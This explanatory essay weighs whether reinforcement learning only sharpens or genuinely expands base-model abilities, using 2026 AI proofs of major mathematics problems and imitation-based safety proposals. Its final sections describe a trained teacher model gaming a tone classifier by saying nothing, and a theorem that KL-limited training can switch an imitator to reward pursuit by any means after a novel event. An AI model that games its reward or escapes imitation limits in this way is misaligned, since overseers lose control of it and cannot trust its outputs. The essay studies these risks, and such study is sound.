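Many of the 17 solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI put online on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the manuscripts to an unreleased internal model and reports that each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive kind of reasoning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. They include a claimed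 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

If each family answered one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. The true rate could be higher or lower, because a family may cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Few errors have been found so far, but the checking is incomplete. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

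The amount of search behind these results matters a great deal. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told *Scientific American* nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, the trained model solves these problems in one or a few attempts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, considers the claim unverified until outsiders can use the model. Some of the results may not have needed this model. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the commentator thezvi (2026) quotes a user whose agents, running on released models, had already solved some of the same problems.

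### Whether the proofs are correct

A proof that passes Lean's check is almost certainly free of logical errors. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, and that any accompanying paper makes the same argument as the formal proof. Mathematicians have run into both difficulties.

The best-known case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. The proof covers the version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Axios' *OpenAI's historic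 math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents, which cost "millions of dollars". The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper contain different arguments. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The result is therefore probably right, although it may not yet be clear which proof the paper gives.

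OpenAI also claimed in October to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical basis of much of particle physics, is well defined, which is half of another Clay problem. Five physicists checked whether the formal statement matched that half of the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published (Mint, *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

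Ten days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed with several proof-checkers that every step was valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. As of 25 November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), nobody outside the two teams had reported checking that either formal statement matched the original problem. The Navier–Stokes proof also depends on a numerical certificate that the team had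 not yet released.

### What people supplied

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found published solutions that Bloom's catalogue lacked. The 2026 results go well beyond finding existing solutions, but several build closely on human work. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. According to Scientific American, experts also complained that two of the best results in a smaller OpenAI release in August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

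In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand. The result therefore can't be credited to the model or its training alone.

The Navier–Stokes case is harder to interpret. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year with Claude and with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and had put all their drafts into Codex. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his sessions and says he got no answer. If it had, part of the proof would be ordinary human data. Even if it had not, the rumour was useful because it suggested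 that a solution was within reach.

### Systems that join a model to a checker and a search

Two Google DeepMind systems show why a discovery need not come from training. AlphaProof, announced in 2024, combines a language model, a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's, and the proof checker Lean. The model proposes the next step of a formal proof, the search explores what could follow, and Lean rejects invalid steps. Training reinforces the model on each proof the search completes, so the model learned from its own outputs. People wrote most of the original problems, and a separate model translated them into Lean. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. During the contest, it generated variations of the problems and kept training on them, so its answers came from both search and self-training.

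AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, improves computer programs without training its language models further. It keeps a collection of programs, prompts Google's Gemini models to modify some of the best ones, and runs a scoring program on the results. Good programs enter the collection and appear in later prompts. AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Gemini had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so this result does not show what a base model would have found in the same loop.

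OpenAI's system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad in plain text, without a checker, code or mathematical software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports that OpenAI credited advances in reinforcement learning and heavy computation at run time, but did not disclose the details. The published facts don't show how much each contributed.

### Two readings of the same results

On the sharpening view, a result is new to people only because nobody had tried enough of the right things. The base model has read far more mathematics than any person, including Balaban's papers, and already has some positive probability of producing any correct proof. Training then raises that probability enough for such proofs to appear in a few attempts. Witten's remark about the ten Balabans fits this view, as does his guess that the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, where he sees no comparable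 work to build on, is still far off.

The best argument for the expansion view is the length of the proofs. Suppose a proof requires 100 decisions, such as which lemma to prove next, and the base model makes each one correctly 30% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10^52 attempts. If training raises the probability to 95%, the model would succeed about once in 170 attempts. No feasible amount of computation would let the base model match that by sampling whole proofs, even though it would often make each individual decision correctly. The speed of progress in 2026 also supports this view. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, told Sky News that AI had gone within the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

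But if something confirms each decision before the model makes the next, the base model needs only about three tries per decision, or about 330 in total. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it will help with the final proof, so a real search would take somewhere between 330 and 10^52 tries. Nobody has measured where in that range it falls. The speed of progress also doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because a newer model may have had better pretraining as well as more reinforcement learning. Either could explain Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the Erdős problems.

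### The missing comparison

The most helpful comparison would be between a trained system and its base checkpoint, the version saved before any reinforcement learning, on problems the trained system has since solved. Both should have the same tools, budget and papers, and all the papers should predate the solutions, as those in Epoch AI's offline library do.

A base model usually can't operate tools as an agent, so it would fail for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. Researchers could show it examples or briefly fine-tune it on tool use, without including mathematical problems. Checking proofs in Lean would avoid two problems in comparisons on ordinary benchmarks, where a wrong argument can reach the right answer by luck and a correct one can be marked wrong because of where the model put its answer. But reinforcement learning may have taught the skill of writing Lean, so mathematicians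 or a separate model might also have to translate the base model's most promising written proofs into Lean.

One attempt per problem would not be enough. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs to estimate what GPT-5 and other models of its time could solve at all, and the same approach would work here. Astra disproved Erdős's problem 74 in all six attempts, so its success rate is above about 61% at the 95% confidence level. If its base checkpoint failed 1,000 times with the same tools, the base checkpoint's success rate would probably be below 0.3%, and training would have raised the rate at least 200-fold. That would count as expansion at 1,000 attempts. A few dozen successes in those 1,000 attempts would instead put the solution well within the base model's reach.

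At $300 per attempt, the 1,000 attempts would cost up to $300,000, a small part of what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. Running the base checkpoint inside a search like AlphaEvolve's would also show how much of the remaining gap search alone can close. OpenAI and its competitors presumably still have the checkpoints, but none has published such a test.

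## What each view implies for the capability of systems trained on human examples

Some proposals for safe AI assume that a system that learns from people will stay about as capable as people. This assumption looks reasonable if self-training only sharpens what the model learned from human data, but much less so if self-training gives it new abilities. Even sharpening alone, however, can make a system more capable than most people.

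Systems limited to human abilities are appealing because people know how to live alongside agents with those abilities. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI company Conjecture, points out that laws implicitly assume limits on what anyone subject to them can do. Conjecture wants to build systems that reason in human-like steps, so that engineers can predict what the systems can do and users can keep them within the human range. The proposal excludes large black-box models trained with reinforcement learning because nobody can predict what abilities they will acquire. Under this proposal, engineers would limit a system's abilities by understanding each of its components, and training on human data alone would not be enough.

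Other designs rely on imitation more directly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that superhuman results typically come from carrying out human actions faster and more reliably. The paper predicts that other methods will eventually outperform imitation, but suggests that imitators might still be useful as research assistants. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes getting useful work from a pretrained model with prompts that lead it to predict what capable people would write.

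That method becomes dangerous when someone asks for more than people could do, because the model may then predict the writing of an AI, possibly a malicious one. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability that an AI wrote the text following a prompt. If the prompt then specifies that the text contains a correct solution, which an AI would produce 10% of the time and a person once in 100,000 attempts, that probability rises to 99%.

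### Four limits

The claim that a system is no more capable than the people it imitates could refer to any of four limits.

| Limit | What a system at this limit can do | How a system could pass it |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | What a typical person in the data can do | Fewer slips, or knowledge of more subjects |
| The best person | What the best individual at each task can do | Fewer slips, or a mixture of skills that no individual has |
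| All human skills pooled | Anything that people could do by combining existing skills | A kind of step that nobody has taken |
| The base model's rare outputs | Anything the base model produces within a stated number of samples | Training that brings new outputs within that number |

*Conditioning Predictive Models* separates the median human from "max human", meaning anything a conceivable person or group could do. The gap between the two is large. If one person in a thousand has each of four skills, independently of the others, then one in a trillion has all four, and probably nobody alive does. A model that learned from specialists in each skill might have all four. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this argument to reject the idea that imitation limits a system to human level, since developers train models on almost all written text, not one person's work.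 It adds that computers can search faster than people, and that millions of copies of a model could exchange information much faster than people can talk.

However, a model can have the four skills without being able to use them together. In the composition experiments, reinforcement learning on separate skills often failed to teach a model to combine them.

The limit set by the base model's rare outputs may be lower than the limit set by pooled human skills if the model learned some skills badly, or higher if it occasionally writes a solution that nobody has found. Unlike the other limits, the limit set by rare outputs rises with the number of samples, so any estimate of it has to specify that number.

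### Fewer slips in a 50-step task

Sharpening can take a model past the first two limits using only steps that people already take. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a person gets each one wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others. The person completes the task correctly with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. A model that takes the same steps but gets each one wrong only 0.1% of the time succeeds with probability 0.999^50, or about 95%.

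Mild sharpening is enough to produce this change. If each step has one right version and one wrong one, raising their probabilities to the power 1.78 and rescaling them to sum to 1 cuts the slip rate from 2% to 0.1%. The table also includes a longer task and a careful expert who slips 0.5% of the time.

| | Slips per step | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 2% | 36% | 0.004% |
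| Careful expert | 0.5% | 78% | 8% |
| Sharpened model | 0.1% | 95% | 61% |

On the 500-step task, the typical person would succeed about once in 24,000 attempts, while the model would succeed more than half the time. From the results alone, this might look like a new ability. In practice the gap would be smaller, because people check their work and catch many of their slips. A model's slips may also be correlated, with one bad assumption spoiling many steps. The chess models that beat the weaker players they learned from probably did so by making fewer slips, but the model trained on the strongest group did not surpass that group.

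A design that is safe only while the system stays below the best person therefore cannot treat sharpening as harmless.

### Mistakes that most people share

The calculation depends on the right version of each step being the most common one. Suppose instead that one of the 50 steps depends on a belief that 60% of writers get wrong in the same way, and the other 49 are unchanged. Because the steps are independent, sharpening whole answers has the same effect as sharpening each step.

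| Power | Right on the step with the misconception | All 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 40% | 15% |
| 1.78 | 33% | 31% |
| 4 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Mild sharpening helps because the gain from removing slips outweighs the harm from strengthening the misconception. Strong sharpening leaves the model almost certain to fail, and a majority vote among its answers would fail too. Huang and colleagues allow for this, since their account of self-improvement requires the model's own score to rise with the quality of the answer. Training with a verifier could correct the misconception, because 15% of the base model's attempts are right, so a group of 8 rollouts has a 72% chance of including a success to reinforce.

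The verifier would have much less to work with if almost nobody held the right belief. Silver and Sutton write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that an agent that learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned from the people of 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton argue that without similar contact with the world, an agent becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

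This is a strong argument against relying on sharpening alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the related argument that a model trained to predict text learns whether someone would write a statement, which is different from whether it is true.

### Sampling the base model as a forecast

If sharpening were the only effect of self-training, developers could estimate a system's limit before training it by measuring the base model's pass@k at a large k. Training could raise the single-attempt score towards that figure but not above it.

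In Yue and colleagues' comparison of six algorithms, the base model's pass@256 was an upper limit on the trained models' first-attempt scores but a loose estimate of them. Those scores ended more than 40 points lower, so a developer who used pass@256 to plan for the trained model's actual performance would have greatly overestimated it.

Sampling works better when the goal is to rank models. Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and must choose among several versions. A high score after fine-tuning can be misleading, so *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) recommends the version with the best pass@k at large k, which can be measured without a reinforcement learning run. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved partway through pretraining and found that those with higher pass@k beforehand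 generally had higher pass@k afterwards.

The same study found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, and it describes this as expansion. That is accurate at 32 attempts, but the base model might have solved the same problems with more attempts.

The number of samples needed for a forecast depends on how much training the model will receive. Suppose practice on one problem has no effect on any other. Training can then reinforce only the solutions that appear among the model's own rollouts on that problem. A run that visits the problem 50 times, with 16 rollouts each time, draws 800 answers. A solution with a probability of one in 800 would appear once on average, and an evaluator who drew 2,400 answers from the base model would have a 95% chance of seeing it. Rarer solutions could still appear during training by luck, but only on a small share of problems. Under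 these conditions, the forecast is practical and fairly precise.

Shared parameters make it less reliable to forecast a trained model's capability from the starting model's answers, because practice on other problems can make a solution common before the model has ever sampled it. The clearest example is DELTA, where the starting model failed all 128 attempts at each HAS puzzle. A forecast from those attempts would have been zero, yet the trained model solved nearly all of the puzzles. Even at the highest starting success rate plausibly consistent with those failures, an evaluator would have needed about 13,000 answers to a problem for a 95% chance of seeing one success.

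Forecasts for individual problems are harder still. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) sampled 256 answers per problem in most of its base-model tests and 64 from each trained model, then looked at problems the base model had solved between 1 and 25 times. Independent reinforcement learning runs tended to improve on the same problems, so the gains were not random. But other trained checkpoints predicted these gains better than signals available before training. Developers can therefore make a useful forecast only if they have already trained a similar model. The study also left out problems the base model never solved, where an unexpected gain would matter most.

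The scoring problems that affect pass@k comparisons also distort forecasts. Lucky answers make the forecast too high on tasks with few possible answers, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes, and unfinished or wrongly formatted answers make it too low. For one of the two base models in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, the share of unfinished answers correlated at 0.26 with the gain from training, so format explained some, but not most, of the improvement.

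The forecast also applies only to the set-up the evaluator tested. An evaluator who samples whole proofs learns little about what the same model could prove in a search that checks each lemma.

### What sets the limit if training expands reach

On the expansion view, the limit on a system's capability depends on the verifier, the supply of problems and the model's ability to combine skills. Silver and Sutton, who make the most ambitious case for this view, argue that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that those data can't contain new theorems or technologies. They conclude that further progress must come from data the system generates by acting and observing the results. Their main example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

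Silver and Sutton also distinguish two kinds of reward. In one, a person judges an action before seeing its consequences, as when an expert rates a cake recipe by reading it. In the other, the reward comes from the consequences, as when someone rates the cake after eating it. They argue that the first kind usually imposes an "impenetrable ceiling" on the system's performance, because the system can't discover strategies that the judge undervalues.

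The ceiling Silver and Sutton describe is set by what people can recognise, which is often much more than what they can produce. Someone who could never have found a proof may still be able to follow it. Rewards from human judgement can therefore take a system past the best person wherever checking is easier than solving, although they fail when a good idea looks bad to experts. Silver and Sutton's strongest examples of discovery, AlphaZero and AlphaProof, combined exact rules with search, so they do not show that ordinary RLVR would do as well.

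*FetchMan* (2026) tests the idea of a ceiling more directly. It trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk to objects and pick them up by imitating a scripted controller. More demonstrations helped only up to a point, and the robot's performance levelled off below the controller's. The paper calls this an imitation ceiling and uses reinforcement learning to move past it. The result shows that an imitator can fall short of a single fixed source, and that training with a reward can remove that limit. It is weaker evidence about language models, which learn from millions of people with different strengths.

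If the expansion view is right, knowing that people wrote all the pretraining text gives little assurance about how capable the trained system will be. DELTA also supports this inference, because whether the same starting model mastered the HAS puzzles depended on the choice of rewards. No one could have predicted the outcome from the pretraining data alone.

Other evidence shows that the training data still matter. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' symbol arithmetic experiments, reinforcement learning never gave a model a solution method that was missing from its worked examples. *Primitives and Paths* also cites experiments with controlled pretraining mixtures, in which reinforcement learning mostly strengthened behaviour already established in pretraining. Leaving a skill out of the data may therefore keep it out of the trained model, at least for a while. But developers can rely on this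 only if they know which skills are missing, and internet text lacks few basic skills. Records of the training data can support the claim that a model doesn't know a particular method, but not the broader claim that it will stay at human level.

Rogers (2026), a computational linguist, disputes that experience can replace human data. She argues that dependence on human knowledge is unavoidable when that knowledge is a large part of what the system models. A program can generate Go games on its own, but it can't invent the facts in a summary or the ways people actually use a language. In her view, synthetic data can teach a model the form of a task but not its content.

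Forethought, a research organisation, considers a related objection to the idea that AI systems could rapidly improve their own software. It accepts that developers now improve their data by drawing on a reservoir of human expertise, and that above human level "the reservoir is empty". It expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce data better than any person could write, and a model can produce better examples by thinking for longer.

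These positions conflict less when applied to particular subjects. Practice can't reveal an obscure fact about a person, and ProRL became worse at recalling such facts during its training. A proof checker can confirm results that no person has written down, and the mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a general ceiling at human knowledge. Experimental science lies between the two because experiments can check a model's ideas, but only slowly. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug would still need long trials, which may slow AI self-improvement.

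The verdicts used in training can also get worse as people withdraw from the process. Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels, from human judgement of each answer to a loop in which the model, its rewards and its tasks all develop together. They warn that at the top level, the parts of the loop may adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stagnates or declines. They also say that the levels do not measure capability, so a system that needs less human input is not necessarily more capable. Starting from human data also does not necessarily limit a system to human ability.

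### Whether staying close to an imitator bounds behaviour

Developers could try to combine the two approaches by training a base model to imitate trusted people, then using reinforcement learning to improve it only within a fixed KL divergence of the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a limit may fail to control an advanced system.

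Part of the problem is that a system can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator, having seen only limited examples, gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The imitator still matches the people closely. A trained system that behaves exactly like the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes does something they never do.

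Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on simpler ones. For each hypothesis, the proof constructs a twin that predicts the same behaviour until a certain event first happens, and then predicts pursuit of the reward by any means. The training data can't distinguish the two, since the event hasn't happened yet. If the twin takes Δ more bits to describe, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. A trained system can therefore switch to the twin's behaviour with a one-off KL divergence of about 0.7 × Δ nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

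If Δ were 1,000 bits, the total penalty would be about 700 nats. Over 100,000 tokens this is only 0.007 nats per token, so a per-token penalty might have little effect. More human data would not remove the problem, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened before grows extremely slowly as data accumulates.

No computer can run the ideal imitator, so the researchers tested part of the argument on a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive in tone. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the base model for the teacher. The researchers gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

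With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. Staying silent after that used little more, because the base model predicted further silence. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher moved in the same direction less successfully. A second language model preferred the base model's teaching in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat teacher.

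The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't show the catastrophic behaviour the theorem allows or confirm the assumption that strategies with nearly maximal reward are simple. The theorem proves only that a bad strategy exists within the limit, so training might never find it.

A limit on KL divergence from the base model constrains ability in the same way as bad behaviour. Making an outcome certain when the base model gives it probability p requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats. A limit of 10 nats is enough to make certain an outcome that the base model produces once in 22,000 attempts, and 20 nats is enough for one that it produces once in 485 million. An evaluator would need about 1.5 billion samples from the base model to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer outcome in advance. A limit that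 looks tight may therefore allow abilities that evaluators have no practical way to forecast.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) propose a more cautious imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the trusted people assigns to it. If three plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. When the hypotheses disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help. These requests become rarer as it learns.

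With high probability, one of the plausible hypotheses correctly describes the trusted people. In that case, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do, so a KL limit measured from the imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the people. A system then can't take an action that the people would never take under any finite limit.

This guarantee covers forbidden actions and does not limit the system to human ability. If the people being imitated occasionally produce an excellent solution, training can make that solution routine within the same budget. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman performance", though they acknowledge any such limit could restrict what a superhuman system achieves. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the cautious imitator well enough to use it with a large language model.
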